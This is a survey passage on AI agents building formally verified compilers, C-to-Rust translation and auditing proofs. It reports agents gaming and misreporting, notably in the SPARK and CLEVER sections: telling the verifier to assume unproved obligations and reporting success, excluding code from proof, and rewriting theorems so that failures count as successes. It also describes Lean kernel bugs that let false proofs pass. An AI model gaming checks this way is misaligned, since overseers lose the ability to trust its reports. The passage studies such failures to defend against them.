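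The most ambitious success so far is the back end of Solidus, a planned compiler for Solidity. Solidity is the main language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large amounts of money. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes the finished back end, which translates Yul, the intermediate language of the usual Solidity compiler, into code for the Ethereum Virtual Machine. It took more than 1,700 hours of agent time, worth about $150,000 at list prices. GPT-5.6 did most of the work, and no human read or wrote any of the code.

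The theorem kept changing while the agents tried to prove it, and people had to judge which changes were acceptable. Paradigm found that agents who made this judgement themselves tended to drift from the goal or game it. People also helped with the proof. A contract can call other contracts, and the agents spent days trying to prove that the source and target programs agree for every concrete state those other contracts could be in. A person then suggested proving the stronger statement that the two programs agree however the outside world works, as long as the same call gets the same answer. This was easier to prove because the agents no longer had to describe the outside world.

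The theorem covers soundness but not totality, so only tests show that the compiler accepts useful programs. It also doesn't cover gas, the fee users pay for each operation, so a compiled contract could satisfy the theorem and still cost too much to run. On Paradigm's tests, the code was almost three times as large as the ordinary compiler's.

Paradigm invited the public to reduce the gas used by the compiled contracts. Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* requires every entry to prove the same Lean theorem, `compile_correct`. According to Paradigm's *How it works*, an entry sets a record if it cuts the total gas on a private set of tests by at least 0.1%. Freezing the theorem is a good way to stop agents from weakening a theorem they can't prove, but it doesn't protect against mistakes in the theorem's statement. Paradigm expects that some entries will be able to exploit gaps in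 the verification, and it describes the project as pre-alpha and not ready for production.

### Why some attempts succeeded

The projects differ in several ways at once:

| Project | Translation | What the agents could build on | Part played by people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiRocq pass | one pass between two functional languages | a finished proof of a similar pass | chose the order of work, explained hard steps | complete |
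| Radix | a small language with an interpreter | Lean's documentation and examples | occasional advice | complete, no machine code |
| Axon | a small Fortran-like language to ARM | published methods for verified compilers | one supervisor throughout | complete |
| Solidus back end | Yul to Ethereum code | existing semantics for both languages | decided on the theorem, suggested the proof's structure | soundness only |
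| Basis | JavaScript to WebAssembly | semantics, but no similar compiler proof | apparently little steering | 14 gaps, 17 axioms |

Language size is probably the most important difference. In Axon, evaluating `a + b` reads two numbers and adds them, so clause (b) of the lemma is easy to prove. In JavaScript, `+` can also join strings, and if `a` is an object, it can call a function that the programmer wrote, which may change any variable it can access. Clause (b) is then false, and the proof needs a much more complicated lemma. Exceptions and functions that capture variables complicate it further, and each of these features can interact with the others.

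A template supplies the lemmas and relations that are hardest to invent. Researchers had already formalised JavaScript in the JSCert project, but a semantics is only the starting point for a compiler proof. CertiRocq's agent had a relation known to work on nearly the same problem.

Supervision matters mostly when agents get stuck. The agents in Axon, CertiRocq and Solidus all needed someone to reject a weaker theorem or suggest a different route. We can't tell from five projects with different models how much each factor contributed, and models have improved quickly since Axon. Paradigm suspects that agents will be able to handle a task like Solidus alone before the end of 2026.

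Rinard deals with language size by keeping the verified language small and letting agents translate everything else into it. Claude translated the Livermore benchmarks from Fortran into Axon without difficulty, but no theorem covers that translation, so the guarantee begins only with the Axon program. Solidus currently has the same gap. Its front end does not exist yet, partly because nobody had written a formal semantics for Solidity. Agents have now drafted one, and Paradigm is running a second contest to find where it differs from the ordinary compiler's behavior.

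## Compiling when there is no safe source program

Refinement makes the source program the standard for its translation. That is little help if the source is itself unsafe, or if nobody has written a source program and there is only a specification. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, gives an example of unsafe code that works like this C program:

```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
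    char typed[8];
    int success = 0;
    strcpy(typed, argv[1]);
    if (strcmp(typed, "pa55word") == 0)
        success = 1;
    if (success)
        puts("Welcome!");
}
```

The function `strcpy` copies the user's input into `typed` without checking its length. A long input can overwrite `success`, and the program then welcomes someone who doesn't know the password.

Even the correct password overflows the array. It has eight characters, and C adds a zero byte to mark the end, so `strcpy` writes nine bytes into an array of eight. The program has defined behaviour only for inputs of up to seven characters, and it prints nothing for any of them. A target program that never prints anything is therefore a correct refinement, and so is one that prints a welcome for every input of eight or more characters.

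Wallach asked Google's Gemini to translate his version into safe, simple Rust. The result compares strings of any length and greets only a user who gives the right password, which is evidently what the programmer wanted. But no theorem about the C program favours this translation over the two absurd ones. A guarantee for unsafe source code therefore needs two separate parts:

- **Safety:** the target obeys the safety policy on every input, whatever the source does.
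- **Fidelity:** on every input for which the source has defined behaviour, the target does the same as the source.

### What safe Rust guarantees

Rust can supply the safety part for memory errors. Its compiler rejects a program if a reference might outlive the data it points to, or if one part of the program might change data while another part is using it. When the compiler can't tell in advance whether an array access is within bounds, it inserts a test, and the program stops with an error called a panic if the test fails.

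Wallach expects that rewriting all C and C++ code in safe Rust would eliminate buffer overflows, use after free and type confusion, in which a program treats data as the wrong type. It would not eliminate timing leaks or crashes. A Rust program that crashed when it tried to use a missing value contributed to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025.

The guarantee has an exception for blocks marked `unsafe`, where a program may do things that the compiler can't check, such as reading through a raw pointer. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) states that code has memory and thread safety if it compiles and neither it nor anything it depends on uses `unsafe`. Almost no program meets this condition literally, because Rust's standard library uses `unsafe` to implement growable arrays, locks and much else.

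RustBelt, a machine-checked proof that Ralf Jung and colleagues published in 2018, deals with this problem. It gives each type a logical meaning, a condition that values of that type and the memory they use must satisfy. The proof then has three parts:

1. Any code that the type checker accepts, and that contains no `unsafe` block, behaves as its types promise.
2. A library that does contain `unsafe` blocks needs its own proof that its functions behave as their types promise.
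3. If every part of a program behaves as its types promise, the whole program never triggers undefined behaviour.

Jung and colleagues supplied the proofs for several important library types, including locks and shared pointers. Their theorem applies to a simplified model of Rust that leaves out some features, and it doesn't cover the Rust compiler.

### What an unsafe block leaves to be proved

Here is a function that reads an array element without a bounds test:

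```rust
fn get(a: &[i32], i: usize) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *a.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

The function's type allows any `i`, so the obligation is that `i` is less than the length of `a` for every possible call. That is false, so the function is faulty even if every existing caller passes a valid index. The programmer can either add a test before the read, which makes the obligation easy to prove, or declare the whole function `unsafe`, which passes the obligation to its callers.

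The proof obligation for an `unsafe` block can also involve code outside it. Rust's growable array keeps its length in a private field, and its `unsafe` code relies on that length being correct. A line of safe code in the same module could set the length too high, and the next read might then go past the end of the array. The share of unsafe code in a translation is therefore only a rough measure of how much remains to be proved.

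### Should the translation keep the bug?

Safe Rust does not specify what the translation should do on inputs that trigger undefined behaviour in the C original. One option is to follow the C standard and accept any behaviour on those inputs. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) uses this rule, so it counts a difference between the two programs as a defect only where the C program's behaviour is well defined.

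The opposite answer comes from Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*. If the C program, as compiled by Clang on the test machine, reliably gives a certain output, they expect the translation to give the same output, even if it results from undefined behaviour. The rules lead to very different password programs:

| Rule for undefined behaviour | Correct password | Long input that overwrites `success` |
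|---|---|---|
| Follow the C standard | any result | any result |
| Copy the compiled C program | whatever the compiled program prints | "Welcome!" |
| Stop at the first undefined operation | error | error |
| Do what the programmer meant | "Welcome!" | no output |

A literal copy of the compiled program would preserve the security hole. In practice, Okhravi and colleagues leave tests with known undefined behaviour out of the automatic scoring and assess them separately. They consider silently changing a program's behaviour the most dangerous option, but they haven't decided which alternative is best.

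Stopping the program is the easiest rule to defend, because it requires no guess about the programmer's intentions and safe Rust already does it for out-of-bounds array accesses. But stopping would make this program useless, since nobody could log in. Someone who knows what the program is for has to decide such cases.

### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

*Translating All C to Rust* describes TRACTOR, a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency. TRACTOR aims to translate C automatically into Rust of the quality a skilled developer would write. Wallach, a DARPA programme manager, cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines by hand would cost $1 trillion. TRACTOR began in June 2025 with six teams, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates their tools.

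The laboratory's tests become harder in stages. The first set of small programs avoids heap memory, and the second adds it, along with function pointers and several pointers to the same changeable data. The tests also include three larger projects: a texture generator, the cryptographic library SPHINCS+, and libgit2, a version of the software behind Git that has about 100,000 lines. A translation counts as correct if it gives the expected output on every test, and Okhravi and colleagues do not claim logical equivalence.

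They count individual unsafe operations instead of lines in `unsafe` blocks, but even this count can mislead. One team's tool produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it. The wrapper instead contained its own complete copy of the function and never called the safe one.

Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, report the best published total on an earlier version of this benchmark. Their system, ACTOR, gives a coding agent a short prompt and the C code. A further agent then writes tests that compare the Rust with the C and repairs any differences. The benchmark's own tests stay hidden from both agents. ACTOR passed 325 of 338 cases with the coding agent Kiro, but 128 of those cases are different configurations of SPHINCS+, so it is more informative to separate them:

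| System | Passed, without SPHINCS+ (of 210) | SPHINCS+ configurations passed (of 128) | Share of Rust code left unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR with Kiro | 197 | 128 | 50% |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | 203 | 116 | 53% |
| ACTOR with Codex and GPT-5.4 | 200 | 44 | 39% |
| C2Rust, which uses fixed rules | 204 | 0 | 70% |
| C2SaferRust, a model rewriting C2Rust's output | 154 | 0 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one request | 156 | 0 | 15% |
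| SmartC2Rust | 40 | 0 | 2% |

C2Rust, a conventional translator, passes slightly more cases than ACTOR outside SPHINCS+. But it fails every SPHINCS+ configuration because two files declare the same function with different return types, a conflict that ACTOR's agents found and resolved.

Some unsafe code is unavoidable in the benchmark because many cases are libraries that other C programs must still be able to call, so the Rust has to accept raw C pointers. On the texture generator, ACTOR needed practically no unsafe code, compared with 31% for C2Rust. But on the harder programs taken from real projects, 67% of the code from ACTOR with Kiro was unsafe. Passing the tests is weak evidence of memory safety for these programs, since the Rust compiler doesn't check the raw pointer accesses in most of their code.

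### 112,000 lines without an unsafe block

Intel's TRACTOR team prioritizes safety over fidelity. Its tool, IDEAS, puts the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of every translated module, so the Rust compiler rejects any unsafe block the model writes. Ordinary software chooses which function or data structure to translate next and what to include in the model's input. If other C code still has to call the translated code, a separate layer of wrappers contains the unsafe operations this requires.

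Arvinte and Cornelius used IDEAS with Claude Opus 4.6 to translate a command-line program built on libgit2. About 112,000 lines of C became 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe blocks. The translation cost about $2,500, or about 55 cents for each of 4,600 functions and data structures. They deliberately ran no tests during the translation. The result compiled, and `git help` worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed at once.

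One cause was that the program compared two addresses instead of the data stored there. The model had also left several file operations as stubs. The crashes were controlled panics, so even this broken translation could not corrupt memory. Intel's developers got the program through its benchmark script with eight hours of human work and $6.50 of model use. `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository.

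On the second set of TRACTOR programs, IDEAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced translations that passed every test for 75 of 80 projects. Without test results during translation, it did so for 73. Many old C projects have few tests, so Intel's developers asked a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to write some. Its tests covered an average of 88% of the branches in 68 libraries, and gave the translator feedback as useful as that from the expert-written tests.

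Idiomatic Rust is harder to get right than Rust that imitates C. On 50 samples from CRUST-Bench, a set of C projects with tests, *SACTOR* (2026) reports an average success rate of 85% for C-like Rust and 52% for idiomatic Rust.

### Wrong answers in safe code

All these success rates depend on tests, and the tests miss many defects. Hassnain surveyed 34 AI-based translators and re-tested the 11 that had released both the original C and their own runnable Rust. He ran both versions on new inputs and counted a difference only if the C showed no sign of undefined behaviour. All 11 had released defective translations. He found 160 defects, and the systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations.

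For 81 of those 86, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that reveals the defect. One translator, VERT, used a model checker, which explores all inputs up to some bound. The model checker passed a function that computes n² instead of n(2n − 1), which gives 9 instead of 15 for n = 3. No run could get past a step that came before the comparison, so the model checker never compared the two programs. The check had been tested on translations known to be wrong in only one of the 34 systems, though this simple precaution would have exposed the problem.

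Hassnain also found defects in 36 of the 149 ACTOR translations he tested, including 26 that ACTOR had counted as correct. About half of ACTOR's defects concerned reading numbers. For instance, C's usual functions accept a space before a number, but Rust's standard parser rejects it. These defects mostly appear on unusual inputs, but attackers choose such inputs on purpose. The true number of defects is probably higher, because the re-tests caught only 20% to 91% of the bugs Hassnain planted, depending on the system.

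Another translator, FLOURINE, produced a function that should pack four bytes into one 32-bit number but adds them up instead. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, it returns 337, not 775,475,992. If a C program used a wrong number like this as an array index, it might overwrite unrelated memory, whereas a safe Rust program would use the wrong element or stop. Memory safety limits the damage from a wrong translation, but it doesn't protect a program whose security depends on the value itself, such as an account number or a permission. Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *SafeTrans* that some classes of vulnerability in C code persist after translation into Rust.

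### Adding checks to the C program instead

A compiler can also make C safer without translating it into another language. SoftBound, which Santosh Nagarakatte and colleagues published in 2009, records the start and end of the memory that each pointer may access. Before the program reads or writes k bytes at address p, the compiled code tests whether

start ≤ p and p + k ≤ end

and stops if this is false. A machine-checked proof shows that these tests prevent out-of-bounds access in a model of C. Preventing use after free requires further records, such as a unique number for each block of memory. The more recent Fil-C compiler covers both kinds of error, with help from a garbage collector, which frees memory automatically.

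This method has a big advantage in fidelity. The source code stays the same, and the program behaves as before on inputs without memory errors, so nobody has to test a rewritten version. The disadvantage is speed. SoftBound's full checks increased running time by more than 50% on average, whereas the Rust compiler does many of the same checks before the program runs. Runtime checks also stop the program at every memory error, so the password program would reject its own password, which Gemini's translation accepts.

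Processors can do some of the checking with less overhead. Wallach describes memory tagging on recent Apple devices, which attaches a 4-bit tag to each pointer and each block of memory and stops the program if a pointer's tag doesn't match that of the memory it accesses. There are only 16 possible tags, so if the system chooses them at random, about one bad access in 16 goes undetected. Tagging therefore makes attacks harder but can't support a proof that they are impossible.

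Adding checks is currently the safer choice for an old program that is fast enough and rarely changes. Translation makes more sense for code that people will keep developing, or that the checks would slow down too much. Wallach points out that a team will give up its old C code only if it has evidence that the new version is equivalent, and that producing this evidence is harder than translating the code.

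### A specification with only one possible answer

If there is no source program at all, somebody has to state what the new program should do. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a language in which people write only specifications. This one describes the largest element of a list:

```
func largest(items: seq<int>) -> m: int
requires |items| >= 1:
    m in items
    for x in items:
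        x <= m
```

The word `for` doesn't start a loop here. The last two lines mean that every x in the list is at most m. Compilation then takes four steps:

1. An ordinary program, the translator, turns the specification into definitions and proof obligations in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier.
2. An AI model writes an implementation and the proofs.
3. Dafny's verifier accepts them or returns error messages, in which case the model tries again.
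4. Dafny's ordinary compiler turns the accepted implementation into an executable program.

Write pre(x) if x is a permitted input, and q(x, o) if the specification allows output o for input x. For an implementation f, the main obligations are:

- **Unambiguity:** if pre(x), q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂.
- **Existence:** if pre(x), then there is an o such that q(x, o).
- **Correctness:** if pre(x), then f finishes and q(x, f(x)).

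If the programmer forgets the line `m in items`, the specification allows 5, 6 or 1,000 for the list [3, 5], so the proof of unambiguity fails. Without the requirement that the list be non-empty, the proof of existence fails, because an empty list has no largest element. A model therefore can't exploit a gap in the specification, as it could if its output only had to satisfy the incomplete specification.

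A specification can be unambiguous and still be wrong. If the programmer mistakenly writes `x >= m`, all three obligations hold and the function returns the smallest element. Henniger and colleagues recommend stating the same requirement in several ways, so that the verifier can detect a contradiction if one of them is wrong.

Djinnlang also restricts the side effects of the model's code. Functions can't have any. A procedure lists its effects, such as printing, in order, and the translator generates the code that connects them to the outside world. The model therefore can't add a network request of its own. Djinnlang can't yet express a general rule such as "no network traffic after the program reads a credential", though its developers plan to add this.

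To stop the model from cheating, the translator regenerates the definitions before each check. It rejects solutions that assume unproved facts or call external code, and every obligation must appear in the solution word for word.

### How the two models compared

Henniger and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to compile three specifications: a Sudoku solver, a compression program that must find the shortest encoding, and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both models proved all 256 obligations, but they made very different trade-offs between the cost of compilation and the speed of the result:

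| Program | Specification | Obligations | Claude Fable 5.1, first version | GPT-6 Astra, first version | Time for one test task after optimisation (Claude / GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 70 lines | 61 | 1.8 hours, $51 | 13 minutes, $4 | 0.13 s / 47.8 s |
| Compression | 81 lines | 63 | 6.3 hours, $236 | 23 minutes, $9 | 0.63 s / 25.6 s |
| Interpreter | 166 lines | 132 | 1.3 hours, $73 | 13 minutes, $3 | 18.5 s / 189 s |

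The specifications don't constrain speed, so each model could choose a slow algorithm. This could become a security problem if a model wrote code that is deliberately slow on certain inputs or whose timing reveals a secret. GPT-6 Astra's first compression program also ran out of stack space and crashed on all three of its large test inputs, even though the verifier had accepted every proof.

The largest test was Djinnlang's own translator. Its specification has 4,088 lines and leads to 2,106 obligations. GPT-6 Astra proved them all over several days in 31,823 lines of proof, using tokens that would cost about $1,950 at list prices. While people were still drafting the specification, the process exposed four mistakes in it, because those mistakes led to obligations that were impossible to prove.

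Users of Djinnlang still have to trust the translator, the Dafny verifier, the solver it uses, and the compiler that produces the executable. The proofs are about the Dafny code, so a bug in that compiler could produce an executable that lacks the proven properties.

### What 49,280 proof obligations cover

Agents can also work from published standards. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote cryptographic code, several network protocols and a chat client in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for formal proof. The agents read the standard, wrote the code and its formal contracts, then ran the verifier GNATprove and revised their work until it passed. A human supervisor gave general directions but wrote no code or proofs for these programs.

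GNATprove discharged 49,280 obligations, of two main kinds. If a line stores x + y in element i of an array, the sum must not overflow and i must be in range. These obligations concern run-time errors, and they arise from the code without anyone asking for them. Functional obligations arise only if someone writes a contract about the result, for example that a function computes a certain hash of its input. Philipp's figures by module show how unevenly the functional proofs are distributed:

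| Module | Obligations | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 34,820 | Correct function for SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519; mainly no run-time errors for the rest, including the post-quantum schemes |
| IKEv2, used in private networks | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| TLS 1.3 and the chat client | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
| SSH, used for remote login | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
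| Certificate authority | 2,696 | No run-time errors, plus correct function for reading data formats |
| Hash map | 5,039 | Correct function |

The three modules proved only to be free of run-time errors account for 6,725 obligations. The other 42,555 come from modules with functional proofs for at least some of their code, but many of these also concern run-time errors, since code with a functional contract must still avoid overflow. A person wrote the hash map, so 44,241 of all the obligations concern code written by agents.

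For a policy about memory errors, the relevant proofs are those against run-time errors, and they cover every module. They don't establish that the protocols are secure, and the proved code still had several functional defects. Philipp also had to watch for cheating by the agents. One agent that couldn't prove some obligations told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. When instructions forbade this, agents excluded code from the proof instead. Such exclusions are hard to ban automatically because they are sometimes legitimate.

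One encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in labour, though this rests on a single comparison.

### How often agents finish the whole job

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents succeed alone, which a project doesn't show if an expert chooses the tasks and helps when agents get stuck. It uses 43 software projects in Lean, adapted from existing Python, Dafny, Verus and Rocq projects. Each project fixes its data types, the functions it needs and the properties they must satisfy, for a total of 743 functions and 2,705 properties. An agent has 90 minutes, and a project counts as solved only if the agent proves every property.

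| Agent | Solved when it writes code and proofs | Solved when it writes only proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

No agent solved ten of the projects in either mode. Yet the best agent proved 87.3% of the individual properties when it also wrote the code. The hardest properties depend on facts about the whole project. An agent has to discover these facts and prove them as a chain of lemmas before it can start on the property. Agents also settled on an implementation early and rarely changed it when a proof got stuck.

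These rates understate what agents can do now. The two Claude agents were still writing proofs when their time ran out, and all four configurations use older models than the two in the Djinnlang study. Those newer models completed every specification they received, though one model took over six hours on a single program. Three specifications are too few to estimate a success rate on projects like Vero's.

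Letting agents write the code sometimes made the proofs easier. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one and proved all 250 properties, compared with 201 for the original algorithm. The simpler code was correct but less efficient.

A later optimisation step can recover some of that speed. Ye and colleagues had agents rewrite Lean functions and prove the new versions equal to the originals. The simple original serves as the specification. It is complete by construction, people can run it to check that it does what they want, and it doesn't change while the agent looks for faster algorithms. Among the proved improvements to small functions, the median speedup was about 12%, but a few much larger ones raised the geometric mean to 85%. In the larger applications, agents proved 92 rewrites, and 15 of the resulting functions ran faster than their counterparts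 in the original C, C++, Go or Rust programs.

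## Testing the assumptions that the proof rests on

A machine-checked proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, but not that the definitions match the real language and processor, or that the software around the proved code works. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but has no proof of its own. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to John Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. It also gives Ramana Kumar's division of the trusted base into three parts: formal models, such as a model of a processor; parts of the system without a model, such as the linker; and the tools that check the proof.

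Someone who receives a compiler labelled "proved safe" can examine its trusted base in six steps:

1. Read the theorem and every definition it uses.
2. List the axioms behind the proof, and compare the theorem with a copy that the proof's producer could not edit.
3. Exhibit a program that satisfies the theorem's hypotheses.
4. Run the same code in the machine model and on a real processor, and compare the results.
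5. Fuzz the parts that have no proof, including the runtime.
6. Write down what is left, and decide whether to trust it.

### Reading the theorem and its definitions

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, each with an English description and a formal specification written by people. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI agents write their own specifications from the English and try to prove them equivalent to the official ones. This exposed arguable errors in 80 of the 161 official specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

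In 48 of the 80, the mistake involves a pitfall of Lean itself. Suppose a policy should require A, that n is the array's true length, and also B → C, that if the program accesses element i, then i is less than n. Someone writes this as

A ∧ B → C

Lean parses A ∧ B → C as (A ∧ B) → C, because "and" binds more tightly than "implies". If n is not the true length, A is false and the whole formula is true, so the policy permits any access. Twelve of CLEVER's specifications contain this kind of precedence mistake. Others use a list function that returns a default value when the index is out of range. In a semantics for memory, that choice would turn an out-of-bounds read into an ordinary read of zero, leaving no out-of-bounds error for the proof to rule out.

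Proofs often succeed despite such errors. Of the 81 problems with flawed definitions (including one with a faulty helper function), Claude still proved an implementation correct for 34. These included 13 of the 17 problems whose flaw made the specification too weak, but only 21 of the other 64. Weak specifications are also the dangerous ones, because they let unsafe programs through.

An auditor can use the comparison method. A second agent gets only the English description, writes its own version of the theorem, and tries to prove the two versions equivalent. If they differ, a person has to decide which is right. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 together flagged 77 of the 81 flawed problems and raised 8 false alarms, mostly where the English allowed two readings. Claude's proof attempts had a median cost of $1.17, but comparing versions of a programming language's semantics would cost more because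 the semantics is much longer than a CLEVER specification.

This method can't find a requirement that nobody wrote down in any form, but tests against independent software sometimes can. Such tests revealed two defects in the agent-written SPARK code, even though Philipp reports that the code had met every proof obligation.

One mistake was in the SSH code. SSH derives each session key by hashing a shared secret K, a hash H of the handshake, a letter X that selects the key, and a session identifier, in that order, but the agent put X before H. No contract stated the order, so no proof obligation covered it. The handshake appeared to work because it depends only on H, and the mistake surfaced when the code exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

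The other defect was in the agent's implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. Its encoder packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version. The encoder passed the official tests for that version, and only the tests for the larger versions exposed the error. An auditor should therefore run published tests for every configuration and not rely on tests from the agent that wrote the code, which may share its mistakes.

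### Gaps, axioms and altered statements

Searching a Lean proof for the word `sorry` does not find every gap. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B that compiled and did not contain the word. One step tried several methods in turn and fell back on `apply?`, a search command, which left the goal unproved. The command `#print axioms` revealed the gap because its output listed `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean uses in place of a missing proof.

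The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this command and names three harmless axioms: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any other axiom the command lists is an extra assumption that a person has to judge.

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows why a proof's assumptions need testing. It presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a checked proof of the theorem. The proof uses native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom. By Lean's definition, a slice of a string that starts far past the end is empty, but the compiled version returned the entire string. Combining the definition with the compiled result proves that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and every theorem follows from that contradiction. Lean's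 kernel worked correctly, and the proof's axiom list included the extra axiom.

Proofs about compilers may well have good reason to use native evaluation, because `bv_decide`, Lean's tool for proving facts about machine words, depends on it. According to Lean's manual, such uses are generally trustworthy, but external checkers can't recheck these proofs because they don't have access to Lean's compiler.

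An agent can also prove a different theorem from the one requested. In the CLEVER study, Kimi often added a hypothesis to the theorem or rewrote a specification it was supposed to leave alone, and some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes. Sosso and colleagues had to add a check that restored the original text.

Lean's comparator tool solves this problem more generally. The auditor writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the auditor's statement. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system in which agents write Rocq proofs about real-time scheduling, also runs its audit in a separate process, so that changes the agents make to their own Rocq session can't affect it. The protection in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) is weaker. Its tools stopped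 the attacks its developers tried, but they run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could deliberately disable them.

### Bugs in the proof kernel

All these checks depend on Lean's kernel, and in the summer of 2026 people found several ways to make it accept false theorems. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed it on 22 July. Hulin's method worked only for code running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator.

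Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

Comparator did not stop this attack. The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug. However, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda had an unrelated bug, and that a single proof could exploit both. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released in August, fixed further bugs, including another that comparator would have missed.

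An agent just trying to finish a compiler proof is unlikely to stumble on such a trick. But the Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, which seems sensible when an agent is rewarded only when the kernel accepts its proof. The practical defence is to recheck old proofs with the newest kernel and at least one independent checker. Two checkers can still fail together, as Kumar showed, but an attacker would need a bug in each.

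### A program that satisfies the hypotheses

A theorem can have a complete proof and still be vacuous, if nothing can satisfy all its hypotheses. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. Its translation back into English looked faithful to the original, but two of the formal hypotheses contradicted each other.

The developers now run an automatic test for theorems whose hypotheses contradict each other. They replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion and probably derived a contradiction from the hypotheses. The test can miss such a theorem if the proof happens to mention the conclusion.

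Exhibiting an example is more conclusive. For a refinement theorem, the auditor picks a source program S and proves that there are a target program C and a behaviour B such that

Comp(S) = OK(C), Defined(S) and C ⇓ B

An example program that satisfies all of the theorem's hypotheses shows that they don't contradict each other. One example isn't enough, because the empty program might satisfy hypotheses that exclude every program with a loop. There should be an example for each feature that matters, such as a loop, an array write and a system call.

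The same test works on definitions inside an unfinished proof. Some of the simulation relations in Basis's JavaScript compiler were vacuous. Testing them this way would mean asking for a pair of related states in which the source program is about to call a function.

Equivalence theorems also need examples. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other. Two specifications that no program can meet are therefore trivially equivalent, and Claude proved two such equivalences. These cases can be excluded by requiring a program that provably meets each specification.

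### Comparing the machine model with a real processor

Axon passes all the earlier checks reasonably well, but random tests exposed faults in its processor model and in the printer that writes out its assembly code.

ACDC, the system behind these tests, ran in July 2026. According to *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, each test was a sequence of 6 to 32 instructions, and 6,760 of the first 8,200 sequences gave a mismatch or another failure. Because a single faulty instruction can make a whole sequence fail, this doesn't mean that most of the instructions were faulty. With 19 instructions per sequence, the middle of the range, a failure rate of about 9% per instruction would produce about as many failed sequences.

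Claude Code's five repairs cost $19.19 in total, including $1.39 for a final session that found nothing more to fix. The next 4,600 sequences all matched. By the 3/n rule, the remaining failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,500 for sequences drawn the same way.

The most interesting repair concerned floating-point comparison. The model took the 64 bits that represent each number, read them as a signed integer, and compared the integers:

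| Number | Its bits, read as a signed integer |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4,611,686,018,427,387,904 |
| 1.0 | 4,607,182,418,800,017,408 |
| −1.0 | −4,616,189,618,054,758,400 |
| −2.0 | −4,611,686,018,427,387,904 |

The old rule for comparing floating-point numbers orders positive numbers correctly, but it makes −1 smaller than −2. It also treats 0 and −0 as different, although the floating-point standard makes them equal. Finally, it assigns an order to NaN, the special value for an undefined result such as 0/0. The new rule has four possible outcomes: less, equal, greater and unordered, which is for comparisons involving NaN. The agent had to revise 24 lines of proof, but the main theorems stayed the same.

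ACDC found this defect only after another one, in the printer, had been repaired. The printer had been writing comparison results to the wrong register, so a wrong comparison made no visible difference. This is a good reason to rerun the tests after every repair.

### Which defects could reach compiled programs

Axon's model contains only instructions that the compiler uses, so none of the five defects is irrelevant. But the compiler may never use an instruction in the way that triggers the fault. Nothing in the campaign settles this directly, though the details allow a reasonable guess:

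| Instruction | Defect | Likely effect on compiled programs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a constant | The printed text was invalid for large negative constants | The build fails, but no wrong program runs |
| AND or XOR with a constant | The printer always used register `w0` and only 32 bits | Wrong results if the compiler uses another register or wider values |
| Shift | The model and the processor disagreed on shifts by more than 63 places | Wrong results only if a program can shift that far |
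| Store a condition, or branch on one | The printer always used `w0` | A wrong branch if the compiler keeps the condition elsewhere |
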